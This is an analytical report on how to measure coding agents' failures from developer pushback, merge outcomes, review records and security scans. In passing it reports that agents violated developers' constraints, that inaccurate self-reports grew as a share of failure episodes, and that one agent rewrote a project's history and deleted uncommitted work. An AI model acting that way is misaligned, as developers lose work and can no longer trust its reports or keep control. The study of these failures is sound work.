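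This ranking shows what developers complain about, which may differ from what agents most often get wrong. Developers can fix a small bug in the editor without telling the agent, but they are likely to object when it ignores a direct instruction. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data captures constraint violations and overreach more completely than minor coding errors.

The shares also differ by setting. Violated constraints appeared in 49.49% of episodes on the command line and 32.26% in editors, while faulty implementations were more common in editors (22.89% against 8.49%). The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause.

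Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 episodes per user turn in command-line sessions. Baumann and colleagues' pushback rate of 45.7% is roughly nine times as high, although their data also comes from command-line agents. Tang and colleagues combine repeated objections to the same problem into one episode, leave out cases where the agent did as it was told, and ignore minor friction. Treating the 45.7% as an error rate would therefore give a very different result from counting episodes.

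In 44.10% of the episodes with misread intent, the judge attributed the mistake to a gap in the developer's request. These attributions are uncertain, because two researchers who labelled causes independently agreed on only 65% of episodes, and the judge could not assign a cause to 26.85% of the full set.

From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes per user turn fell, while violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes. Agents may still have violated constraints less often than before. For example, if episodes fall from 100 to 60 over the same number of user turns and the share with violated constraints rises from 30% to 45%, the number with violations falls from 30 to 27.

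#### What the validation shows

The first pass extracted 29,896 episodes, and the second kept 53.9% of them. In about 42% of the rejected episodes, the model had applied its own standard of how an agent should behave, usually without any complaint from the developer. The rest depended on information missing from the log. Most often, the model had labeled an action as not carried out when the exported chat might have omitted the tool call. Without the second pass, the reported number of failures would have been 85% higher.

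Two people then checked 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. This precision doesn't measure how many genuine episodes the second pass discarded, but two further checks suggest the losses were modest. When the researchers loosened the filter and read 30 of the episodes it newly let through, 27 were false. Annotators also rated how completely the pipeline had captured the valid episodes in 30 sessions, and the average was 1.77 out of 2.

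The labels attached to each episode vary in quality. The judge matched the researchers' agreed labels 96% of the time on whether the conversation showed a resolution, 84% on the form of failure and 64% on the severity of the damage.

The judge's low accuracy on severity affects one of the study's main results. According to the judge, the developer lost only effort and trust in 90.50% of episodes, while 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse and 0.07% caused damage that was hard to reverse. Suppose the 100 episodes in the accuracy check had roughly this mix, with 90 labeled effort-and-trust. The judge was wrong about 36 of the 100, and at most 10 of those mistakes can be among the other labels, so it wrongly placed at least 26 episodes in the effort-and-trust group. By the researchers' own labels, between 54% and 74% of episodes would then belong in that group, not 90%. The rest might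 include more reversible damage, but also episodes in which the developer lost nothing or no outcome was visible.

The claims that most episodes wasted effort and reduced trust, and that lasting damage is rare, are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. The 0.07% represents 11 episodes, including one in which the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. A 2% rate across the full set would mean over 300 cases. They add that developers were often there to catch mistakes before they spread, so the low rate may not hold for agents that work unattended.

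### What silence can mean

Rare corrections from users are weak evidence that an agent is doing good work. In Tang and colleagues' data, only 9.33% of episodes ended with a visible resolution. In the others, the developer had complained, but the rest of the conversation didn't clearly show whether anyone had fixed the problem.

In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The study was designed to record episodes in which the developer objected, so it leaves out most errors that an agent repaired before anyone complained. The 2.99% figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely detect their own mistakes.

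If a developer receives a new login page and sends no further message, there are at least four explanations, and other records can help to tell them apart:

| Silence may mean | What other records would show |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The developer commits the code unchanged, and it needs no repair later |
| Inattention | A large change goes from edit to commit faster than anyone could read it |
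| Abandonment | No commit follows, and the same request may reappear in a new session |
| An off-log fix | The committed code differs from the agent's last version |

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often users don't complain about failures. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and about 63% were labelled as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Common patterns included a confident wrong answer that the user accepted, and a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't quite asked.

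The 79% figure should not be applied to coding agents. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain about the response. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Visible failure was also more strongly associated with software development than with the other common topics, perhaps because developers can run code and see it break. The labels are also uncertain. Two language models agreed on 94% of them, but both could be wrong where they agree.

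Failures can remain hard to see even as models improve. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, and failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Each conversation again ended with the model's reply, so this test can't show whether users would have complained later.

A team can measure its own invisible failures by reviewing a random sample of turns that drew no pushback. In this invented example, pushback falls by a quarter from one month to the next:

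| Per 1,000 turns | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with pushback | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, agent errors (60%) | 240 | 180 |
| Turns without pushback | 600 | 700 |
| Error rate in the reviewed sample | 10% | 20% |
| Estimated silent errors | 60 | 140 |
| Estimated total errors | 300 | 320 |

A dashboard of corrections would show a clear improvement even though the agent's work had become slightly worse. The reviewers' error rate is an estimate, so a real comparison would need a sample large enough to distinguish 10% from 20%.

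### Telling trust from neglect

Automatic approval and few corrections are reasonable if the agent has done similar work well and someone still checks the result. They can also mean that nobody is checking the agent's work. Approval time, the size of the change and later fixes can help distinguish these two cases, especially when considered together.

Approval time is an upper limit on how long the developer spent reading before permitting the edit. If someone approves a 400-line edit in two seconds, they did not read it first. If they take twenty minutes, they may have studied every line or been away from their desk. Only short times are informative, and they must be compared with the size of the change, since two seconds may be enough for a one-word edit. Automatic approvals should be left out of the average because no person decides on them. Otherwise, approval times will appear to fall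 whenever more users turn off manual approval.

A developer who approves quickly may still read the whole change before committing it, so the time from the agent's last edit to the commit is a second upper limit on review time. Later fixes, unlike added features, are evidence of whether the lack of checking did harm.

| Pattern | More likely explanation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval, regular interruptions, few later fixes | Active supervision | Users may interrupt because the agent is slow |
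| Quick approval, small changes, few later fixes | Trust with some basis | The tasks may be easy |
| Quick approval, large changes, immediate commits, many later fixes | Neglect | The code may be difficult for anyone to get right |
| No pushback, heavy editing by hand before the commit | Corrections outside the log | An automatic formatter may have changed the lines |

Quick commits matter less where a colleague formally reviews the code before it is merged.

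Outcomes can also help explain why interventions fall. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Both results together are better evidence that the staff's trust was justified than the fall in interventions alone. However, Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, so the success rate would not reflect errors that both the users and Claude missed.

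A team can test automatic approval more directly by sending a random 2% of automatically approved edits to a second developer, who decides whether to allow each one without knowing what happened to it. If the second developer refuses one edit in 200, approving each edit by hand would prevent few mistakes. If they refuse one in ten and the original developers corrected hardly any of those edits, the correction rate understates how many edits were wrong.

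## Interpreting code review and merge outcomes

When a developer opens a pull request for an agent's work, the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. These decisions are easy to count, and open-source projects make them public, so researchers have compared agents across thousands of repositories. But maintainers close many pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code, and they merge many that nobody appears to have reviewed.

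| Metric | Definition | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | Share of pull requests that the project merges | Whether open ones count |
| Time to decision | Time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it | Whether the agent was still working when it opened |
| Changes requested | Share of pull requests on which a reviewer formally asks for changes | Whether unreviewed ones count |
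| Review rounds | Number of times a reviewer responds to a new version | Whether bots count as reviewers |
| Follow-up fix rate | Share of merged pull requests whose faults a later change corrects | The period, and how the analyst matched fix to fault |
| Revert rate | Share of merged pull requests that somebody later undoes | The period |

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests in a month. By month's end, the team has merged 60, closed 25 without merging them, and left 15 open. Ten of the closed ones are duplicates, because developers ran the agent several times on the same task and kept the best attempt. Of the 75 merged or closed pull requests that weren't duplicates, people reviewed 30 and merged 21 of those. The other 45 had only a bot review or no review.

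| Pull requests counted | Merge rate |
|---|---|
| All | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Decided | 60 / 85 = 71% |
| Decided, without duplicates | 60 / 75 = 80% |
| Reviewed by a person, without duplicates | 21 / 30 = 70% |

The 80% is close to a success rate per task, while the 60% includes the duplicates that somebody had to close. The 70% is how often people accept the agent's work, counting only the pull requests they chose to review.

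Open pull requests are hard to interpret because some have been waiting a day and others have been ignored for months. Recording every pull request's status at the same age, such as 30 days after it opened, makes the comparison fairer. Excluding open pull requests makes the time to decision look too short, because the slowest decisions haven't happened yet.

Counts of review comments need similar care. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) studied what reviewers refer to in their comments and excluded comments by bots and by the pull request's author. Otherwise, a developer's exchange with an automated style checker would look like a discussion between two reviewers.

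### Merge rates in AIDev

Most studies of agents' merge rates use AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed the dataset's 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, most of them from the first seven months of 2025. Projects had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. Excluding the open ones, the merge rate is 76.8%.

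Projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's. An unusually large share of Copilot's were still open. The median time to decision was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

Part of this gap probably comes from when each product opens a pull request. In 2025, Copilot's cloud agent opened a draft pull request as it started work, so its failed attempts became pull requests too. A Codex user could look at the finished change and discard it before opening a pull request. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and do 60 well. If one opens a pull request for every attempt, its merge rate is 60%. If the other's users discard 30 of the 40 bad attempts first, its merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. The time to decision differs for the same reason, since Copilot's includes the time it spends writing the code.

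Commit counts fit this explanation. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that the median merged pull request had one commit for Codex, three for Devin and four for Copilot. However, Codex users may have assigned smaller tasks. Nobody can measure the effect of workflow from AIDev alone, because it doesn't contain the attempts that users discarded. A company with its own logs can avoid this problem by dividing merges by tasks started.

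#### Adjusting for the repository

Agents also work in different repositories, and some merge nearly every pull request. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) adjusts for this with a mixed model, which estimates the log-odds of a merge as a baseline plus effects for the agent, the period and the repository. The data covers closed pull requests in Python repositories up to November 2025. The raw rates below are the paper's counts of merged pull requests divided by its counts of closed ones.

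| Agent | Raw merge rate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Codex has the highest raw merge rate, but Claude Code has the highest model estimate. The raw rate weights every pull request equally, so a few projects that merge hundreds of Codex's pull requests can raise it. The model's estimate is for a typical repository. Claude Code's estimate is based on only 191 pull requests, compared with 5,954 for Codex, and the difference between the two agents is not statistically significant.

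Claude leads despite working in larger and more complex repositories, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that this means it performs better. The statistical model can't establish this because it doesn't adjust for task difficulty or for attempts that users discarded before opening a pull request.

Copilot's merge rate is 43%, 60% or 70% in these two studies, depending on the method. Most of the difference between 43% and 70% probably comes from whether open pull requests are counted, though the studies also cover different languages and dates. A published merge rate is therefore a poor target for a company's own agent unless the company counts pull requests the same way.

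### Why maintainers reject pull requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found that it is often unclear whether a low merge rate is evidence of bad code. They read 353 rejected agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. Two people labelled each one independently, and their agreement was about 0.90 after correcting for chance.

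The study counted an agent failure when tests or other checks failed, or when a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Workflow reasons included duplicates, changes replaced by newer work, inactivity and pull requests opened as a test. The study labelled cases with no recorded reason as unknown.

| | Agent failure | Workflow | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (113 rejections) | 47.8% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
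| Devin (153 rejections) | 24.2% | 45.1% | 30.7% |
| All five agents (353 rejections) | 35.7% | 31.2% | 33.1% |

Agent failures account for at least 35.7% of the rejections. The share would be 68.8% if every rejection with an unknown reason were an agent failure. Among rejections with a visible reason, it is 53%. The unknown cases could easily include many failures, because maintainers may close a change without comment when they find it hopeless.

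Nachuma and Zibran examined 30 unmerged pull requests and attributed ten to disagreements over design, seven to incomplete solutions and only two to failing checks. Under a narrow definition of failure that requires evidence that the code didn't work, an annotator could leave out most of the design disagreements. Whether these disagreements count against the agent depends on whether anyone had told it what design the maintainers wanted.

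The reasons studies find for rejection differ with the rejected pull requests they examine. According to Farrag's summary of earlier work, one group of researchers annotated rejected pull requests by hand and found that most were abandoned, duplicated or failing their builds or tests. Another group found that functional failures dominated among rejections with review comments, but most rejected pull requests had no inline comments. Reviewers have more reason to comment when something is broken than when they close a duplicate.

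Rejections for workflow reasons can explain much of a gap in merge rates between agents. In the dataset Peralta and colleagues sampled, projects merged 71.0% of Codex's pull requests and 53.6% of Devin's, a difference of 17 points. Removing the estimated share of workflow rejections from each agent's total raises the rates to about 75% and 68%, which reduces the difference to 7 points. This correction may raise Devin's rate too much, since a developer who closes one attempt in favor of a later one may have asked for the later one because the first was bad.

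### Merging without review

A merge is evidence of quality only if somebody judged the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked the review records for the same 33,596 agent pull requests and found no review of any kind for 61.4%. Another 7,625 had reviews only from AI agents, so about 84% had no recorded review by a person. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly cite 61.4% as the share without human review. Both percentages include rejected and open pull requests, so they don't show what share of merged ones went unreviewed.

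Human pull requests in the same projects fare little better, so the 84% is less alarming than it seems. Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests in repositories that contained both. The table shows their counts, recalculated as shares of all pull requests.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews from AI agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
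| At least one review by a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human review comments per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

In these repositories, people reviewed agent and human pull requests about equally often. The very low overall rate of human review must therefore be due in large part to the other repositories, where people rarely review agent pull requests.

The content of human comments did differ. About 26% of those on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. The last row of the table excludes these instructions, as well as commands to other automated tools, but it still includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it overstates how much real evaluation took place.

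A developer may have read the code even if the pull request has no review. Codex's commits appear under the developer's own GitHub account, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a developer who reads every line in Codex, opens the pull request and merges it leaves no review. Reviewers can also approve code without reading it, so comparing approval times with the size of the change is useful here too.

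Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or added commits. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits before merging. The remaining 5.5% were unclear. Revisions after feedback or reviewer commits occurred in 59% of Copilot's merges but in only one of Codex's 167. When a reviewer finishes the work, the analyst should count the merge as a joint success and record who wrote the last commits.

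Excluding pull requests that only bots reviewed can also distort a comparison between agents. Peralta and colleagues excluded them before drawing their sample, which removed 595 merged pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started from the same 6,774 merges, and comparing the two sets of counts shows that 589 of the 595 were Copilot's. The filter removed 41% of Copilot's merges and none of Codex's.

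Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge. Reviewers may ignore pull requests that look unpromising, so this doesn't show that review improves an agent's chances. Large changes were less likely to be merged, as were pull requests whose history was rewritten during review. Extra commits and added tests made no clear difference after controlling for these factors.

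### Maintainers' judgments of code that passes tests

In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem of missing reviews by paying maintainers to review patches. METR asked whether maintainers would merge patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a patch solves one of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

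Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they had no automated checks and had to ignore missing tests.

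The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark.

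Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or failed to solve the issue despite passing the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A model with 34% acceptance could therefore have an adjusted score from about 43% to 63%. The gap between the adjusted scores and the benchmark's pass rates is probably too large for this uncertainty to eliminate.

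The models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers, so METR does not claim that they are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Many of the style problems might disappear after one round of comments. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents. The results aren't directly comparable with those of a similar earlier METR study, which used METR's own staff as reviewers and tested one model on 18 much larger tasks.

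In the human baseline, experienced maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so a single rejection is a noisy judgment of an agent's work outside benchmarks too.

### Follow-up fixes and who writes them

If reviewers miss a fault, someone may have to correct it after the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for such corrections to merged agent pull requests in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They searched the same repository for later pull requests that AIDev classed as fixes, were merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files, not counting routine files such as changelogs.

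Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% were followed by a bug fix in the same files. An LLM judge checked whether the later pull request corrected something the earlier one had introduced, which reduced the share to 4.5%. A person checked a sample of the judge's positive labels and found that 90% were right. Counting every later bug fix would therefore have made the fix rate look about five times as high.

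Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes, while people opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. For human merges, people opened 89.1% of the fixes. Even when an agent opened the fix, a developer may have found the fault and asked the agent to repair it. Excluding Codex, whose commits carry no marker, 76.4% of the agents' fixes contained only agent commits.

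These results probably overstate the agents' role. The researchers looked for fixes among the pull requests in AIDev, which contains only a sample of human pull requests, according to Duma and colleagues. The study had 6,774 agent merges and 5,044 human ones, although agents opened only about 4% of closed pull requests in the Python repositories that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied. Many fixes by people must therefore be missing, which would inflate the agents' share of fixes. The missing fixes would also lower the recorded fix rate more for human merges than for agent merges, because people write most of the fixes to human code, so the true odds ratio may be less than 1.62.

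Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a different method, tracing bugs back to the commits that introduced them. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones. The agent pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The claim that agent merges need more repair is therefore uncertain.

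Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the number of commits was a useful warning sign. Within a repository, a pull request with about ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Review activity was less consistent. Across all repositories, merges that later needed a fix had slightly fewer review comments and other review events, but within a repository they had more. Projects review code so differently that a team should look for warning signs in its own history.

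### Two studies of workplaces

Company data can show what happens when employees have to review a growing volume of AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

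Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, an engineering analytics product. Their figures below come from the Pipeline Mag article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The magazine labels the article as AI-generated, so the figures are worth checking against the original paper.

| | He and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
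|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2.09 times the baseline per active developer | Up 23% |
| Lines of code | Median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines | Up 30%, with pull requests no larger |
| Revisions | No more review rounds for AI-labelled pull requests | Changes requested on 25% of pull requests, up from 13% |
| Review time | About 20% longer for AI-labelled pull requests | Up 49% |
| Outcome | Merge rate down from 91% to 85%, revert share slightly lower | No significant rise in resolved issues |

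The 2.09 figure simply compares April 2026 with early 2025. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that adopting and using AI raised a developer's pull request output by about 46%. Developers chose when to start using AI, so even this estimate may partly reflect factors other than the tools.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Since each developer was also opening about twice as many pull requests, the number left unmerged rose from about 1.9 to 6.6 per developer per month.

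The merge rate also doesn't measure how closely people checked the code. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

The revert results are weaker evidence of quality than they appear. He et al. measured the share of new pull requests that were reverts, which falls if output grows faster than reverts. They estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their previous level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Developers were therefore undoing more work, even though the share fell. It would be better to follow each merged pull request for a fixed period and record whether somebody undid it. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as an outcome, because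 a revert can reflect a redesign rather than a defect.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors often had to repair their AI-labelled work. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The researchers couldn't see which files each fix changed, so they treat this result as only suggestive.

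#### More changes requested

Chen and Stratton's results could mean that agents produce worse drafts, so reviewers send more of them back. Pipeline Mag favours this explanation because the pull requests were no larger. But reviewers may also have become stricter. An engineer interviewed for the study said that after AI-generated code caused outages, new rules required senior approval for it. The share of workers who review code also rose by 14%. If more pull requests received a proper review, reviewers would request changes more often even if the code was no worse.

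Other evidence on revisions is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference when it compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Commenting on a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

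The two workplace studies' findings on output are compatible. Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12% of the pre-adoption average, but He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data, so the company they studied may have doubled its pull requests without resolving many more issues. They found that the extra pull requests were larger and more often features or bug fixes, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study had no such common target, and many had probably invested less in AI than a company with unlimited tool budgets. Demirer and colleagues similarly found a smaller increase in finished software than in code on GitHub.

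If reviewers start requesting changes twice as often, a company can adapt METR's method to find out why. It could give reviewers a mix of recent agent pull requests and ones from before the agent arrived, with author names and original decisions removed. If reviewers reject many of the older pull requests that colleagues once approved, standards have risen. If they still accept the older ones but send back the agent's, the pull requests have got worse.

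## Measuring vulnerabilities and failures after merge

A merged change can still contain a flaw that neither the tests nor the reviewer caught. A security scanner can search every commit for dangerous patterns immediately, but it reports only suspected problems. Production records can show which changes later caused real failures, though these are rare, are discovered late and often have several causes.

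### Counting introduced vulnerabilities

Baumann and colleagues scanned the commits in *SWE-chat* with Semgrep, a static-analysis tool that checks code against a library of rules. They counted the findings that were present after a commit but not before it, in the files that the commit modified. A team can apply the same method in five steps:

1. Scan the repository as it stood just before the commit and just after it, using the same scanner version and the same rules.
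2. Keep only the findings in files that the commit changed.
3. Match the two lists by rule, file and flagged code, then subtract the earlier findings. Matching by line number would make old flaws look new.
4. Divide the new findings by the number of added lines and multiply by 1,000, leaving out generated files and copied libraries.
5. Have two people check a random sample of the findings without knowing who wrote the code.

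Suppose a commit adds 400 lines to a login service. The scanner reports five findings before the commit and seven after it, and one of the original five is gone. The commit fixed one finding and introduced three, a rate of 7.5 new findings per 1,000 added lines. If reviewers decide that one of the three is harmless, the rate falls to 5. A rate from a single commit means little, so analysts should total the new findings and added lines across many commits before dividing.

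#### False alarms and missed flaws

One Semgrep finding in *SWE-chat* concerns code that inserts a string called `target` into a command and passes the command to the shell. Semgrep reports such code in the same way whether or not an attacker can exploit it. An attacker who controls the string could add a second command that deletes the user's files, but nobody can exploit the code if only the developer's own build script calls it, always with the same three names.

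False alarms distort a comparison when they are more common in one group than another. Suppose the recorded rate of findings is four times as high in agent code as in human code. If reviewers confirm 80% of the findings in human code and 40% of those in agent code, the rate of confirmed findings is twice as high in agent code. The sample of findings sent to reviewers should therefore include enough from each group to estimate both percentages.

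Scanners also miss flaws, especially in a program's design. In March 2026, researchers linked Claude Code to a vulnerability in the program MyTube that let anyone become an administrator by registering a passkey, without logging in first. Every line of such code can look normal because the flaw is a missing check. To estimate how many of these flaws a scanner misses, a security specialist has to read a sample of the changes it didn't flag, concentrating on logins, permissions and payments.

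The weight given to serious findings can decide which agent looks worse. Suppose one agent introduces 12 minor findings and another introduces two minor ones and two that let an attacker run commands. The first agent has three times as many findings, but if a serious finding counts as ten minor ones, the scores are 12 and 22, and the second agent looks worse. If it counts as four, the scores are 12 and 10, and the first agent looks worse. An analyst should therefore publish the count at each severity as well as any weighted total.

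Severity labels also mean different things in different tools. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used another analyser, SonarQube, to compare the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain, and many of these were labelled "critical" or "major". Critical code smells should therefore be counted separately from critical vulnerabilities.

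### Vulnerability rates by coding mode

In the September 2026 release of *SWE-chat*, vibe-coded commits introduced about four times as many findings per added line as human-only commits. The April release showed a much larger gap:

| Findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Collaborative | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 0.76 | 0.47 |
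| Overall | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The vibe coding rate fell from about nine times the human-only rate to about four times as the dataset more than tripled. Agents may have improved, but the mix of projects also changed, and the April estimate may have been based on few findings.

Vibe-coded commits also fixed more findings, at 0.52 per 1,000 lines in the April release, compared with 0.04 for human-only commits. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that vibe-coded commits made more security-relevant changes, both fixes and introductions. Part of the difference could be an artefact of the method, because moving a flawed function from one file to another can count as one fix and one introduction.

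Subtracting the vulnerabilities a pull request fixes from those it introduces avoids that problem but hides changes that cancel out. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agent pull requests that drew no discussion and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A pull request that removed one flaw and added a worse one would be among them. Introduced and fixed findings should therefore have separate columns.

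#### How few lines the comparison may rest on

The overall rate of 0.13 is surprisingly close to the human-only rate, given that vibe coding accounts for 41% of sessions. Weighting each mode by its share of sessions would give an overall rate of about 0.27. The published figure is more likely to be weighted by lines. If so, and if *v* is the vibe-coded share of all added lines and humans wrote the rest, then:

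0.12(1 − *v*) + 0.47*v* = 0.13

This gives a *v* of about 3%. Any collaborative lines would lower it, since their rate is above 0.13. But the published rates are rounded, so the true share could be as high as 6%.

Baumann and colleagues don't report the number of findings or a confidence interval, so the precision of the 0.47 is hard to judge. If the commits contained a million added lines, 3% of them would be 30,000 lines with about 14 findings, and a standard 95% interval would run from 0.26 to 0.78 per 1,000 lines. With ten million added lines, there would be about 141 findings, and the interval would run from 0.40 to 0.55.

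Even these intervals assume that findings are independent, and they are not. In *SWE-chat*, 33% of findings came from a single rule about GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs. The rule flags a job that refers to outside code by a version label, because the owner of that code can later move the label to malicious code. A short configuration file with six such references could produce six findings. On the line-weighted reading, vibe-coded commits produced only about a tenth of all findings, so this one rule could account for all of the vibe-coded findings or none of them. Resampling whole repositories instead of single findings would give a more realistic interval.

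The small vibe-coded share also suggests that some of the other commits are very large. People often commit copied libraries, data files and lists of package versions, which add thousands of lines but few findings. If half of the human-only lines were of this kind and produced no findings, the rate for the remaining human code would be 0.24, and the rate for vibe-coded code would be about twice that of human code instead of four times.

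#### Whether vibe coding causes the difference

The published rates are raw, so they also reflect any differences in what people use each mode for. As a hypothetical example, suppose web services have 0.8 findings per 1,000 lines and code libraries have 0.1, no matter who writes them. If 60% of vibe-coded lines are in web services but only 5% of human lines are, the overall rates are 0.52 for vibe-coded lines and 0.135 for human lines. Vibe coding appears almost four times as risky, although it makes no difference within either kind of project.

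The programming language and the task can have the same effect. Semgrep has more rules for some languages than others, and 13% of the findings in *SWE-chat* came from a rule about how JavaScript code joins file paths. A developer who asks an agent to build a file-upload page will trigger such rules more often than one who fixes a spelling mistake by hand. Developers who let an agent write everything may also know less about security, or may be building a prototype they never intend to release.

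A project's existing code can also influence what an agent writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether agents that read a repository for context copy its vulnerable patterns. If they do, an agent could write less secure code in a badly secured project than it would elsewhere.

The definition of vibe coding also contributes to this gap, as it did for retention. Vibe-coded commits are those that people barely corrected, so their rate reflects both the agent's code and the light human editing. The rate is therefore more useful for judging the practice of committing agent code with little editing than for judging whether agents write worse code than people.

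To get closer to a causal answer, an analyst could compare commits by the same developer, in the same repository and language, for the same kind of task. Assigning each finding to the agent or human who wrote the flagged line would also remove the need for the three modes. The present evidence supports the narrower claim that vibe-coded commits in this collection introduced more Semgrep findings per line and deserve closer checking.

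### Security-related pull requests

Agents also do security work deliberately. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the titles and descriptions of AIDev's 33,596 agent pull requests for words such as "vulnerability", "password" and "token", and found 2,598 candidates. Reviewers judged that only 1,293 of these had security as their main purpose, so a keyword count alone would have doubled the apparent amount of security work. Every match on "CVE", the prefix of the identifiers for published vulnerabilities, was genuine, but for broad terms such as "patch" and "token", only 13% to 37% of matches were.

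| Main change | Pull requests | Median time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| New or extended security feature | 554 | 10.0 hours |
| Vulnerability fix | 506 | 3.4 hours |
| Configuration or compliance | 134 | 0.9 hours |
| Dependency update | 113 | 4.4 hours |

Fourteen pull requests appear in two categories. Most pull requests involved more than one action, and the most common actions were refactoring (957 pull requests), testing (755) and documentation (692).

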